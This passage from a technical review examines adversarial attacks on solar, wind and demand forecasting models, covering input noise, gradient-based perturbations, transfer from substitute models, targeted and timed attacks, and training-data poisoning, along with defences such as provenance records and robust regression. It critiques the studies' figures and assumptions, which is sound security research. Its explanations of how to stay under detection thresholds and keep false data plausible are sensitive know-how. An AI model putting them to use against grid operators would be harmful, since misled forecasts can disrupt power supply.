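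Each false reading was x + U(0, ε·max), where x is the true reading, max is the highest irradiance in the data, ε is the noise level, and U is a random number drawn evenly between the two limits. The added amount is never negative and averages half of ε·max. If the highest irradiance is 1,000 watts per square metre and ε is 50%, each reading rises by between 0 and 500 watts per square metre, and by 250 on average. The error is mostly bias, because this average shift accounts for three quarters of the mean squared error in the readings and random scatter accounts for one quarter.

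The table gives the resulting nRMSE, as a percentage of plant capacity, for March and then June.

| Noise level ε | Average shift, as share of peak | Transformer | LSTM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.45 / 5.61 | 2.47 / 5.95 | 3.90 / 7.08 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.47 / 5.69 | 2.49 / 5.96 | 5.07 / 8.61 |
| 20% | 10% | 2.52 / 5.85 | 2.75 / 6.04 | 7.54 / 10.49 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.01 / 6.32 | 3.77 / 6.55 | 15.34 / 19.35 |

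LightGBM's error at the highest level is roughly that expected of a model that converts false irradiance directly into false power. Such a model would have an nRMSE of about 29% in daylight, or about 20% if half the readings fall at night and cause no error. LightGBM also cannot forecast much more than the highest output in its training data, which limits its error around noon.

The neural networks did much better, although the nRMSE slightly understates how much their errors grew. The transformer's nRMSE in March rose by less than a quarter, from 2.45% to 3.01%, but its mean absolute error rose by 77%, from 596 to 1,054 kW. The LSTM's mean absolute error rose from 552 to 1,441 kW. A steady upward bias adds error in the many intervals where the forecast was nearly right, and squaring gives those intervals little weight. Nguyen and Pham's four error measures all ignore the sign of the error,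 so they do not show how much of the increase was over-forecasting, which inflated irradiance would be expected to cause.

The highest noise level is not a realistic attack, because readings that jump by up to half the peak every five minutes would look odd on any chart. The formula also adds noise at night, when even a basic plausibility check would reject the false readings. The row for ε = 10% is probably more relevant to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. At that level, the two neural networks were almost unaffected, and LightGBM's nRMSE rose by 1 to 2 percentage points.

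### Does the type of model explain the ranking?

According to Nguyen and Pham, the LSTM and the transformer can offset a corrupted reading because, unlike LightGBM, they have an internal memory of earlier time steps. They credit the transformer's attention mechanism with doing this best.

The three models did not receive the same data. The neural networks got the previous 288 readings of every variable, a full day, including past power, which the experiment left unaltered. LightGBM got only the current weather readings. Khan and colleagues would call its output an estimate rather than a forecast, since it calculates power from the weather at the same moment. Recent power output is very useful for forecasting a few minutes ahead, even when the irradiance readings are false. LightGBM's only unaltered inputs were two temperatures, and it was already much less accurate than the neural networks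 on clean data.

Nguyen and Pham deliberately left past output out of the boosted-tree model's inputs. Such a model can use past output only if someone supplies it as extra columns, and they regarded those columns as an outside advantage that would hide the nature of the model. That is a defensible way to study memory, but a poor guide to which model a forecasting company should buy, because companies can add the columns.

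Boosted trees compete strongly with neural networks when the columns are added. Sun and colleagues used LightGBM to forecast the next four hours in quarter-hour steps from past power. Its mean absolute error over three test periods was 5.4%, 5.1% and 6.4% of capacity, compared with 5.2%, 5.1% and 6.3% for their purpose-built neural network and 6.1%, 6.0% and 7.3% for iTransformer, a general-purpose transformer. The tree models beat the purpose-built network at 15 minutes ahead in all three periods.

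Sun and colleagues also changed the inputs while keeping a network's basic design the same. When they added a summary of how recent output had differed from what the weather implied, the error in the first period fell from 7.4% to 6.5%. They used only true data, so the result shows how much past power data improves a forecast but doesn't show how each model would respond to false readings.

The ranking of the two neural networks is also doubtful. In June the LSTM's nRMSE rose by 0.60 percentage points and the transformer's by 0.71, reversing the March ranking. The LSTM also had the lower mean absolute error at every noise level in June. The 864 five-minute readings cover only three days of weather, so one unusual afternoon could determine which of two similar models performs better.

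A cleaner experiment would run each type of model with and without past power over a full year, and would falsify the power readings in some runs. Nguyen and Pham kept the power readings accurate to isolate the effect of the irradiance sensor, but an intruder in a plant's site controller could falsify both. Because past power is the neural networks' main protection, falsifying it would remove that protection and add another source of error.

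### Errors in the weather forecast

Chen and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they gave LightGBM summaries of past power. They studied ordinary weather forecast errors rather than attacks. They simulated plants at 100 sites in five American climate zones, using a physics program to calculate each plant's output from weather records. The historical readings were accurate, and only the predicted irradiance and temperature for the next 24 hours contained errors.

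Two settings controlled the irradiance errors. The strength s is their typical size as a fraction of clear-sky irradiance, so when a cloudless sky would deliver 800 watts per square metre, s = 0.1 means errors of about 80, and larger ones under cloud. The persistence ρ is the correlation between one hour's error and the next. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent noise, and as ρ approaches 1 they become something like a constant bias over the day. Errors in real forecasts from the American weather model that Chen and colleagues used for calibration had an average ρ of about 0.5.

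With a perfect weather forecast, LightGBM was the most accurate of the six models, and its RMSE was below 3% of average output in four of the five zones. At s = 0.3, its error was about 27%. Most of the error in a day-ahead solar forecast can therefore come from the weather input, even when nobody has tampered with the data. The 3% figure is unrealistically low because virtual plants have no dirt, outages or faulty meters.

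Which model performed best depended on the strength and persistence of the errors. With strong independent noise (s = 0.3, ρ = 0), the GRU performed best in all five zones. With weaker errors of realistic persistence (s = 0.1, ρ = 0.5), LightGBM performed best in the arid zone and on the High Plains, and PatchTST, a transformer, performed best in the other three. In the humid subtropical zone, PatchTST overtook LightGBM at about s = 0.06 when the errors were independent. On the High Plains, with ρ = 0.7, the GRU did not overtake LightGBM until s reached 0.19, and two simpler neural networks never overtook it.

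A likely reason is that a neural network receives the whole sequence and can smooth out a predicted hour that does not fit its neighbours. LightGBM's separate model for noon receives only the predicted irradiance for noon, so it can do little smoothing. Smoothing fails when errors persist, because the neighbouring hours are wrong in the same direction. LightGBM's error barely changed with persistence, rising from 29.9% to 30.0% of average output at s = 0.5. A steady bias therefore removes much of the neural networks' advantage, which applies mainly to random noise, the least harmful kind of false data.

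These results may also understate the errors a real attack would cause. When Chen and colleagues raised the noise to s = 0.3, the share of LightGBM's predictions attributed to the weather forecast fell by a median of 39 percentage points, and the share attributed to past power rose by 13. A trained model does not reweight its inputs like that, so they had probably trained it on forecasts with similar errors. A model trained on accurate data would keep relying on the weather forecast after an attacker falsified it.

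Location affected forecast error more than the choice of model did. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the six models had errors of 15% to 17% of clear-sky output in the arid zone and 26% to 31% in the humid continental zone, where clouds change in more complex ways.

At two real plants studied by Danner and de Meer, most of the bias in the irradiance forecast carried over into the power forecast. Across nine American locations, the weather forecast overstated irradiance by an average of 11.75 watts per square metre. At the Colorado system, the excess was 20.7 and raised the average power forecast by 18.5 watts per kilowatt of panels. At the Nevada system, an excess of 12.7 raised it by 12.1. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts per square metre, so one extra watt per square metre should add roughly one watt per kilowatt. On that basis, about nine tenths of the bias reached the power forecast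 in Colorado, and nearly all of it did in Nevada. In Nevada, it also cancelled part of an opposite bias in the plant model, so the error in the final forecast depends on more than the size of the false input.

The neural networks in both systems received the previous 24 hours of true output, but the bias still reached their forecasts. Yesterday's output contains little information about tomorrow's clouds, so day-ahead forecasts mostly lack the protection that past power data gave the Vietnamese models at short range. Operators use day-ahead forecasts to decide which power stations to start.

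## How small false inputs are computed to cause large forecast errors

A constant bias in a forecast's inputs adds up, unlike random noise, which mostly cancels out. An attacker who knows how the model responds to each input can cause larger errors than noise or bias of the same size. To make the forecast too high, for example, the attacker raises the inputs that increase it and lowers those that decrease it. Researchers have tested this on solar, wind and electricity-demand forecasts, but only with recorded data, not on a forecasting system in use.

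### Why the direction of each change matters

Suppose a forecaster multiplies each of the last 96 quarter-hour power readings by 0.01 and adds the results. An attacker can shift each reading up or down by ε, for example 1 MW. If every shift pushes the forecast the same way, the forecast moves by 96 × 0.01 × ε = 0.96ε, or 0.96 MW. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the forecast typically moves by √96 × 0.01 × ε, or about 0.1 MW. Aligned shifts therefore move the forecast about ten times as far as random ones, even though every reading is wrong by 1 MW in both cases.

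All the weights in this forecaster are positive, so the most harmful perturbation is a constant bias, which the attacker doesn't need to compute. Trained models usually have both positive and negative weights. Suppose 58 of the weights are +0.05 and the other 38 are −0.05. Adding 1 MW to every reading moves the forecast by 20 × 0.05 = 1 MW, and randomly shifting each reading up or down by 1 MW typically moves it by about 0.5 MW. Raising the readings with positive weights by 1 MW and lowering the others by 1 MW moves it by 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 MW. These false readings also look like noise on a chart, because some are too high and others too low.

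*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input shifts by ε in the direction that pushes the output the same way, the output moves by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. If the shifts have random signs, the effect typically grows only with √n. For weights of equal size, aligned shifts therefore move the output about √n times as far as random ones, which is a factor of 3 for nine inputs and 100 for 10,000.

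Goodfellow and colleagues argued in that paper that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, so the arithmetic above applies to them too. Researchers had previously suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

### Finding the direction with gradients

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but the gradient is a close equivalent. The gradient ∇x J is a list with one number per input, and each number gives the rate at which the error measure J would rise if that input rose slightly. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the signs of these numbers:

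η = ε · sign(∇x J)

Here η is the list of changes to the inputs. Each input goes up by ε if its gradient is positive and down by ε if its gradient is negative. This is usually the worst possible perturbation within the limit for a linear model, but it is an approximation for a neural network because the gradient changes as the inputs change. This approximation still made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits that people could read easily.

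*Projected gradient descent* repeats the step, recalculating the gradient after each small change to the inputs. Whenever an input differs from its true value by more than ε, the method moves it back to the limit. Recalculating the gradient accounts for curvature in the model's response that a single step ignores, so this method usually causes larger forecast errors within the same limit.

Both methods need a true value to push the forecast away from, but tomorrow's output is not yet known. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) faced this problem when they attacked German electricity price forecasts that use the day-ahead solar forecast as an input. They replaced the true price with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. Without the noise, the forecast would be compared with itself, and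 both the error and its gradient would be zero.

If J is the squared error, an attacker who knows the true value pushes a forecast that is already too high further up, while one who doesn't know it may push the forecast down and partly correct it. Experiments that compute the perturbation from the true value therefore somewhat overstate the harm an attacker could do at the time of the forecast, before that value is known.

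Attackers can't directly use gradients against boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps and stays flat in between, but trial and error still works. For wind speed forecasts, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, used a search that compares many candidate changes and gradually concentrates on the most harmful ones, within limits such as 5% or 10% of the true value. They used it against neural networks, but the search needs only the model's outputs. They assume the attacker has full knowledge of the operator's model, but concede that this is hard to get in practice and suggest using a substitute model instead.

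### Perturbations that transfer between models

*Transfer* means that a perturbation computed on one model also misleads another. An attacker without access to the operator's model can train a substitute on similar data and compute the perturbation on that. This works to the extent that both models have learned the same relationships and respond to each input in the same direction. In the first 96-input example, suppose the substitute gives the right sign for three quarters of the inputs. Then 72 shifts push the forecast in the intended direction and 24 push it back, for a net movement of 48 × 0.01 × ε = 0.48ε, which is half the full effect and about five times the effect of random signs.

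Santana, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Photovoltaic Generation Forecast*, tested transfer on data from a 300 kW plant in a university car park in Londrina, Brazil. They recorded the output of one of its six inverters, which peaked at 43.5 kW, every 15 minutes from November 2019 to March 2020. They attacked an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which runs small filters along the sequence of readings. Both models used only the previous 96 power readings to forecast output 15 minutes or 24 hours ahead.

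The simulated attacker had the plant's first two months of data but knew nothing about the forecasting models. As a substitute for them, Santana and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a far simpler model, on the November data. They computed the perturbation from December's data and added it to March's readings, so the attacker did not need to know March's outcomes. The table shows how much the RMSE rose.

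| ε, in standard deviations | LSTM, 15 minutes | TCN, 15 minutes | LSTM, 24 hours | TCN, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 0.10 | 4.6% | 3.7% | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.15 | 10.8% | 10.0% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
| 0.20 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 57.1% | 78.0% |

The limit ε is in standard deviations because the models received their readings in that unit. Average output in March was 8.5 kW. Given the peak of 43.5 kW, the standard deviation cannot have exceeded about 17 kW, the value if the plant were always either off or at full power. The largest perturbation was therefore at most about 3.5 kW per reading. It raised the TCN's day-ahead error from 4.5 to 8.0 kW, or from 10% to 18% of peak output.

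The false inputs degraded the forecasts 15 minutes ahead much less. This is probably because those forecasts depend mostly on the last few readings, which leaves the attacker with few useful inputs, while a forecast for the same time tomorrow uses readings from the whole day.

Santana and colleagues illustrate the danger with a forecast that rises from 10,000 to 17,799 W and leaves the operator short of power, possibly causing an outage. They treat a 78% rise in the RMSE as a 78% rise in the forecast, but the RMSE measures the size of the errors over a whole month, not the change in any single forecast. A gap of 7.8 kW is also far too small to disrupt a public grid.

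A bigger weakness is that the method as described does not keep night readings at zero. The plant is usually off from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m., which accounts for 44 of the 96 readings, so a basic check could expose the attack. If all the weights were equal in size, an attacker confined to the 52 daytime readings would lose almost half the effect. The group's next study, a year later, dealt with detecting and repairing such inputs.

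### Attacks on weather inputs

Tang (2021) attacked a model that depends on weather data, which the Brazilian models did not have. Tang's doctoral dissertation, *Lasso Based Schemes for Solar Energy Forecasting*, gives the full account of this work, which Tang also published as a conference paper with Shiwen Mao and Mark Nelms.

Tang trained a neural network on 2019 data from a solar station in Zhejiang province, China, to forecast irradiance in 15-minute steps two days ahead. Its nine inputs were temperature, pressure, humidity, wind speed, wind direction, month, day, hour and minute. Tang scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and limited the change to each input to 0.01, or 1% of its range. Over the first seven days of 2020, the RMSE was 21.0 watts per square metre with true inputs, 49.7 with inputs altered by the fast gradient sign method, and 94.2 with inputs altered by projected gradient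 descent.

Tang's reported settings for the second attack are odd. It took 40 steps of 0.0001, so it cannot have moved any input by more than 0.004. The second attack therefore did twice the damage of the single-step attack with less than half the shift. If those settings are right, the network's forecast was extremely sensitive to small changes in some inputs. The number of inputs cannot explain the damage, because with nine inputs, shifts that all push the forecast the same way are only about three times as harmful as noise. Tang trained the network for 10,000 passes through one year of data, which may have made it fit small quirks of that year.

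Some of the false data would fail a basic check. The attack altered the time stamps as well as the weather, and a change of 1% of the month's range turns month 1 into about month 1.1, which no real weather file contains. Some of the attacked forecasts also fell hundreds of watts per square metre below zero. Forecasting software can replace negative irradiance with zero, which would have removed part of the measured error.

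Tang then tested transfer by feeding the perturbed data to a model that used LASSO, a form of regression that drops less useful inputs by setting their weights to zero. On the Zhejiang data, perturbations computed on the neural network raised the LASSO model's RMSE from 24.7 to 73.6 watts per square metre. Tang attributes the LASSO model's better resistance partly to a threshold that stops it from forecasting negative values.

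A second test used daily averages from a weather station in Amherst, Massachusetts, and five weather inputs. The RMSE rose from 14.0 to 91.2 with a limit of 0.01, and to 157.0 with a limit of 0.02. These increases seem implausibly large. Even at the 0.01 limit, the perturbation must have changed the forecasts by a root-mean-square of at least 77 watts per square metre. If each of the five inputs moved by 1% of its range, then moving one input across its whole range would have to change the forecast by about 1,500 on average, but daily averages at that station stay below about 400. Temperature, humidity and dew point largely determine one another, so a model could in principle give them very large weights that normally cancel, but LASSO discourages large weights.

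In *Analysis of False Data Injection Impact*, a simple neural network withstood noise best. In another early solar study, *Analysis of deceptive data attacks with adversarial machine learning for solar photovoltaic*, an overlapping team, Kuzlu, Sarp and colleagues (2022), compared the errors of neural-network solar forecasts on a public dataset with and without computed attacks, and concluded that the networks were vulnerable. The two findings are compatible because a model can average out random errors very well and still respond strongly to errors that all push the forecast in the same direction. A test with noise is therefore poor evidence that a forecast can withstand a deliberate attack.

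### Steering a forecast: evidence from wind power

The solar experiments used *untargeted* attacks, in which the attacker seeks the largest possible error, whatever its shape. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses a false forecast in advance and alters the inputs to bring the model's output as close to it as possible. For a solar plant, the target might be the forecast from unaltered data plus 15% at every hour, which would look like an ordinary sunny day.

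The most detailed test of targeted attacks concerns wind power, not solar. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich and colleagues (2023) attacked two kinds of neural network that forecast wind power for the next eight hours. The first was an LSTM that forecast a single wind farm's output from its past 12 hours of output and the predicted wind speed for each of the eight hours. They trained a separate LSTM for each of ten farms. The second network forecast the output of all of Germany from maps of predicted wind speed. It read five maps at a time, each with 100 × 85 points, for a total of 42,500 values.

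The attacker could change only the predicted wind speeds, by at most about 0.5 metres per second. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit so that the change should never alter a typical turbine's output by more than 10% of its capacity. Untargeted attacks with projected gradient descent raised the average RMSE from 12.9% to 15.3% of capacity for single farms, and from 5.2% to 46.2% for Germany. Even the worst of 100 tries with random noise within the same limit raised the German error by only about 7% of its original value.

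Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, and the √n rule supports this explanation. Under this rule, aligned shifts are about three times as harmful as noise when there are eight wind speeds, and about 200 times as harmful when there are 42,500. The comparison does not prove the explanation, because the two networks also differed in design and in what they forecast. The warning still applies to solar forecasts that use satellite or sky images, which also have thousands of inputs.

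In 2021, an RMSE of 46% of Germany's wind capacity equalled almost 30 GW, an error that an operator would hardly overlook. An attacker can be less conspicuous by limiting how the forecast changes. Heinrich and colleagues also tested *semi-targeted* attacks, which aim for a large error but keep the forecast inside a chosen band, such as 25% to 50% of capacity. Their fully targeted attacks tried to produce rising, falling, constant and zigzag forecasts. Both kinds mostly succeeded against the German model. An attacker could make it forecast almost any curve through changes to the wind maps that were mostly inconspicuous, though visible on close comparison.

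The single-farm model was much harder to manipulate. In one example, its forecast closely matched the target only when the limit was 20 times as large, or about 10 metres per second. At that limit, the false wind speeds had roughly the same shape as the false power forecast. The model was responding correctly to false weather data, and no change to the model can prevent that kind of error.

### Choosing the moment

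Most of these experiments altered every forecast in the test period. A real-time attacker would have only recent data and might prefer to act rarely. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, simulated such an attack using minute-by-minute household electricity consumption, not solar output. Their attacker had full knowledge of the model and perturbed fewer than 10% of the time steps, choosing them as the data arrived.

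At the chosen time steps, the forecast's RMSE was up to 2.42 times as high as under an existing attack without selected time steps. The selective attacks were also harder for a detector to identify. Its F1 score fell from 0.37 to 0.17 in one comparison on the household data. This score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The figure of 2.42 compares two attacks, not an attacked forecast with one made without an attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues counted errors only at the attacked steps and gave no error for the same steps without an attack. Their rule selected steps with an unusually wide prediction interval, which normally indicates uncertainty, although they describe the model as confident at those steps. Many of the steps came during peaks in demand, when forecasts are often poor even without an attack.

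The study's results on the household data suggest that the perturbation did not cause most of the error at the steps chosen by the selective attack. If it had, tripling its size should have raised that attack's RMSE by much more than the observed increase from 0.280 to 0.310. Under the non-selective attack, the same change more than doubled the error, from 0.129 to 0.287. The study provides good evidence that timing affects detection, but weaker evidence that timing more than doubles the damage.

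### How realistic the assumptions are

The difficulty of an attack depends less on how many inputs it must change than on how many sources those inputs come from. All 96 readings in the Brazilian experiment came from one inverter, and a weather service can deliver thousands of values in one file. A forecast that combines plant readings, weather predictions and satellite images from separate organisations is better protected, because a breach of one source leaves the other inputs unaltered. In the first linear example, an attacker who controlled ten of the 96 readings could move the forecast by no more than 0.1ε.

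Live readings are also harder to falsify because each one is used in many forecasts. A model that uses the last 96 readings and updates with every new one uses the same noon reading in 96 successive forecasts. Most published attacks compute each forecast's perturbation separately, so they give that reading many contradictory false values. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) required a single false value per reading, within 10% of the true one. They tested four neural networks on data from electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic.

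Under that rule, the fast gradient sign method raised the mean squared error by an average of 3% to 8%, depending on the dataset, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. This is an increase of only about 2% to 4% in RMSE. The test put this older method at a disadvantage, because it produces contradictory values for each reading and Su and colleagues picked one at random. Their own method, which takes all the overlapping forecasts into account, raised the mean squared error by 10% to 26%. When they computed the perturbation on a substitute model, the increase was only 2% to 8%.

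These results suggest that many published figures are too high for attacks on a stream of sensor readings. They are less informative about day-ahead forecasts, where each run may use a single weather file.

Attackers can get the data more easily than they can learn the details of the model. Two months of output from one inverter were enough for Santana and colleagues, and anyone can obtain public weather predictions. A substitute trained on such data is still a guess at the operator's model, because a forecasting company may use inputs, corrections and combinations of models that the attacker does not know about. The Brazilian and Chinese experiments included none of these.

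Keeping false data within physical limits is easy, and some experiments do it. Kortmann and Cramer removed every change to the solar forecast at night and replaced negative generation with zero. Limiting changes to 10%, as Su and colleagues did, would have a similar effect on solar readings, since 10% of zero is zero. Keeping variables consistent with each other is harder. Perturbing irradiance, panel temperature and power independently may raise one while lowering another, but with changes of 1%, the mismatch can be smaller than the sensors' normal inaccuracy.

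The percentages in this literature depend heavily on the error before the attack, as the largest increases show.

| Experiment | RMSE before | RMSE after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santana and colleagues, TCN, 24 hours ahead | 4.5 kW | 8.0 kW | 78% |
| Tang, neural network, Zhejiang | 21.0 W/m² | 94.2 W/m² | 348% |
| Tang, LASSO, Amherst, limit 0.01 | 14.0 W/m² | 91.2 W/m² | 550% |
| Heinrich and colleagues, single wind farms | 12.9% of capacity | 15.3% of capacity | 19% |
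| Heinrich and colleagues, all Germany (wind) | 5.2% of capacity | 46.2% of capacity | 781% |

Tang's starting error of 21 watts per square metre is remarkably low for a forecast made two days ahead without data on clouds or predicted irradiance. The figure includes nights, when a forecast of zero is always right, but over daylight hours alone the error would still be only about 3% of the irradiance at which manufacturers rate panels. By comparison, the best Porto model had an error of 11.6% of capacity.

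If the attack's errors were unrelated to the model's own, raising the RMSE from 21.0 to 94.2 watts per square metre would take an added error of √(94.2² − 21.0²), or about 92. The same added error would raise the RMSE of a more typical forecast from 100 to √(100² + 92²), or about 136. That is an increase of 36% instead of 348%.

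## False data in the training record

The altered inputs described so far distort only the forecasts that use them. Data poisoning, the falsification of training records, can make forecasts wrong even when every live input is accurate.

### How false records shift a forecast

Suppose a forecasting company fits a straight line relating a 50 MW plant's past output to irradiance. The archive has equal numbers of records at 200, 500 and 800 watts per square metre, when the plant actually produced 10, 25 and 40 MW. A least-squares fit chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If the records are accurate, that line is P = 0.05G, where P is power in megawatts and G is irradiance in watts per square metre.

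An intruder then lowers a tenth of the midday records, those at 800 watts per square metre, by 30%, from 40 to 28 MW. The average midday record drops to 38.8 MW, and the fitted line becomes

P = 0.6 + 0.048G

At an irradiance of 800, the forecast is 39 MW instead of 40, which is 2.5% too low. The early-morning forecast is 0.2 MW too high, because the model is a straight line and lowering it at midday makes it less steep, which raises it at low irradiance. A model flexible enough to fit midday separately would learn the whole average shortfall of 1.2 MW, or 3%, which is the share of false records multiplied by the size of the change. If the company trained one model on every plant in a country that expected 8 GW of solar power at noon, a 2.5% error would be 200 MW.

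Random errors mostly cancel in a live feed, and they also mostly cancel in the archive's power readings. In its irradiance readings they do not. If every irradiance record has an independent error with a typical size of 100 watts per square metre, the slope of the line shrinks to

0.05 × 60,000 / (60,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.043

where 60,000 is the variance of the true irradiance and 10,000 is the variance of the errors. The forecast is then about 37.9 MW at midday and 12.1 MW in the early morning, when the true output is 10. Collecting more records of the same quality does not help.

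### Errors at all hours and errors under chosen conditions

If the false midday records all come from the hottest tenth of days, the straight line still forecasts 39 MW at midday, because it has no temperature input. A neural network or boosted-tree model with a temperature input can learn that the plant produces 28 MW on hot days and 40 MW on all others. Its average midday error is still 1.2 MW, but all of it comes from the hot days, when the forecast is 12 MW too low. If the company tests the model on records from the same archive, the false forecast scores well because it matches the false records.

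Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested both kinds of poisoning on rooftop solar forecasts, using half-hourly data from 20 households in New South Wales, Australia. In federated learning, each household trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which averages them into a shared model. Because the data stays with the household, no one else can check it.

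The households worked in pairs, and one household in each pair trained on false records of its past output but true weather data. The table gives the resulting RMSE for the other households, whose data was unaltered, with the largest changes tested. The units are normalised, apparently as a fraction of peak output. "Computed changes" are designed to cause the largest error in a substitute model.

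| Case | Random noise | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| Attack without a defence | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Groups of five instead of two | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Less weight for models that do badly on trusted data | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| Retraining on the household's own data | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| All three defences | 0.069 | 0.069 |

Computed changes to the training data raised the error of solar forecasts by 131%, while random noise raised it by 41%. For household demand forecasts, computed changes raised the error by 46%. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar forecasts suffered more because solar output is very similar from house to house, so a false pattern learned from one house easily carries over to others.

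Sievers and colleagues acknowledge that these are stress tests. In a group of two, half of the output history was false. The largest changes were up to 0.9 in either direction, most of the normalised range, and applied at every time step, even at night. Computed changes a third of that size still raised the error by 41%.

In another test, the false records covered only the period from 10:30 to 12:30. Computed changes raised the solar error in those two hours by 48%, from 0.117 to 0.173. They also raised the error in other hours by 25%, from 0.036 to 0.045, though the absolute increase was only about a sixth as large. This effect on other hours makes such an attack easier to notice. For household demand, the error outside the two hours rose by less than 5%. The experiment does not show whether an attacker could choose the direction of the error.

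In a simulation of small distribution networks, *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of poisoning were much more tightly confined. The poisoned models stayed close to normal accuracy on ordinary inputs and failed only under a chosen condition. Two anomaly detectors did no better than chance.

### Why removing outliers is not enough

Forecasting companies commonly clean their archived data by removing outliers, records that lie far from the rest. *Integrating Data Intrusion Defense Strategy in PV Power Forecasting Framework* (2024), a conference paper from researchers in South Africa and India, tested this defence for short-term solar forecasts. The simulated attacker used explainable AI, methods that estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. The attacker's poisoned data compromised the forecasting model even with outlier identification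 in place.

The paper's most accurate model, which combined a convolutional network, an LSTM and attention, explained 99.69% of the variation in output. That figure compares the models' accuracy and does not measure the damage from false data. The paper is evidence that outlier screening can fail on solar data, but it does not show how large the resulting error would be on a working system.

The result agrees with earlier work on electricity demand. *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-system models (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), describes a 2019 experiment that falsified demand records, temperature records or both. All three versions distorted the forecast despite attack detectors. The review also found much less research on poisoning training data than on attacking models already in use, because researchers tend to assume that training is secure. Fewer of the poisoning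 papers proposed a defence.

In the straight-line example, suppose true records scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 5 MW, or 10% of capacity. A screen that rejects records more than three standard deviations from the line would catch only about a quarter of those lowered by 12 MW. A limit of two standard deviations would catch about two thirds, but it would also reject nearly 5% of the true records. Many of those would come from days with unusual weather, which are particularly important for training the model. An output of 28 MW in full sun can also be genuine if part of the plant was out of service.

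### What retraining does to false records

Regular retraining adds recent records to the training data, including any that an attacker has falsified since the last retraining. If the company trains only on a fixed length of recent history, retraining also drops the oldest records, so false data eventually stops affecting the model, provided the attacker no longer has access.

Suppose an attacker lowers every midday power record in June by 30%, and the company retrains its model each month on the latest 12 months of data. A model that accounts for the season would learn that output is low in June. Its forecasts could look normal from July to May, then be up to 30% too low the following June, when the false records are still its only data for that month. If the company trained on five years of data, only a fifth of the June records would be false, so the error would shrink to about 6% but return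 for five Junes. A longer training period therefore makes the error smaller and harder to see, but also more persistent.

The best evidence on continual retraining comes from a related task rather than solar forecasting. In *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023) forecast the output of a fuel-burning combined-cycle power plant from weather and exhaust readings, using 9,568 records from 2006 to 2011. Their linear model ran on a small computer of the kind that might sit near the equipment, an arrangement called edge computing. The model updated itself as records arrived, and the simulated attacker falsified 5% to 20% of them.

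When 20% of the records were false, the mean squared error rose from about 0.0037 to 0.04, with output scaled from 0 to 1. The square root of this figure, which gives the typical error, rose from about 6% to 20% of the plant's output range. The error grew roughly in line with the share of false records.

Each new batch replaced the previous one in this experiment, so a batch that was one-fifth false made the whole training set one-fifth false. In a five-year archive, one such month would make up only a sixtieth of the data. Rapid replacement should also speed up recovery, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure recovery because they kept falsifying each new batch. They regard forecast errors above 5% as unsafe, a limit that does not suit solar power because even good forecasts often miss by more without an attack.

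### Protecting the archive

*Provenance records* add the source and arrival time of each value to the log of changes. A company can also store a digital fingerprint of the data used to train each version of its model. If it later finds false records, it can identify the affected versions and retrain from the last sound copy of the data. Provenance records show that a value has not changed since it entered the archive, but they don't detect readings that were already false when the plant sent them.

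*Comparison with independent measurements* can catch such readings. Billing meters provide a check on power, but only if the comparison is detailed. In the straight-line example, the false records lower total energy by only 1.6%, which an analyst comparing monthly totals might attribute to missing data. An hourly comparison would show gaps of 12 MW. Billing meters do not measure sunlight, so the irradiance records need a different check, such as satellite estimates. Satellite estimates can be well off in a single hour of broken cloud, so they are more useful for finding a difference that persists for weeks. None of the poisoning experiments described here tested provenance records or either comparison on solar data.

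*Robust regression* limits the influence of records far from the fitted line, whereas ordinary least squares gives them the most weight. In *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), falsifying 10% of the records changed a linear model's predictions of household appliance use by as much as 287%. The paper proposes a regression-based defence for the same kind of data.

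One simple robust method minimises the sum of the absolute errors, so the line follows the median record instead of the mean. In the straight-line example, nine tenths of the midday records are still 40 MW, so the median is 40 MW and the forecast is correct. Real records scatter, so the protection is only partial. With a standard deviation of 5 MW, the midday median would drop by about 0.7 MW and the mean by 1.2 MW. Robust regression fails if the model has a temperature input and the false records are exactly those from hot days, because the model then has no true records for hot days.

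*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tested a more elaborate method on electricity demand in New England, using two years of hourly data for training and a third year for testing. Without an attack, the method was about as accurate as ordinary regression, with an average error of 4.1%. In the paper's tests on artificial data, robust methods tolerated a smaller share of false records as the number of inputs grew. That could be a problem for solar models with many weather inputs, though the paper did not test the method on solar forecasts.

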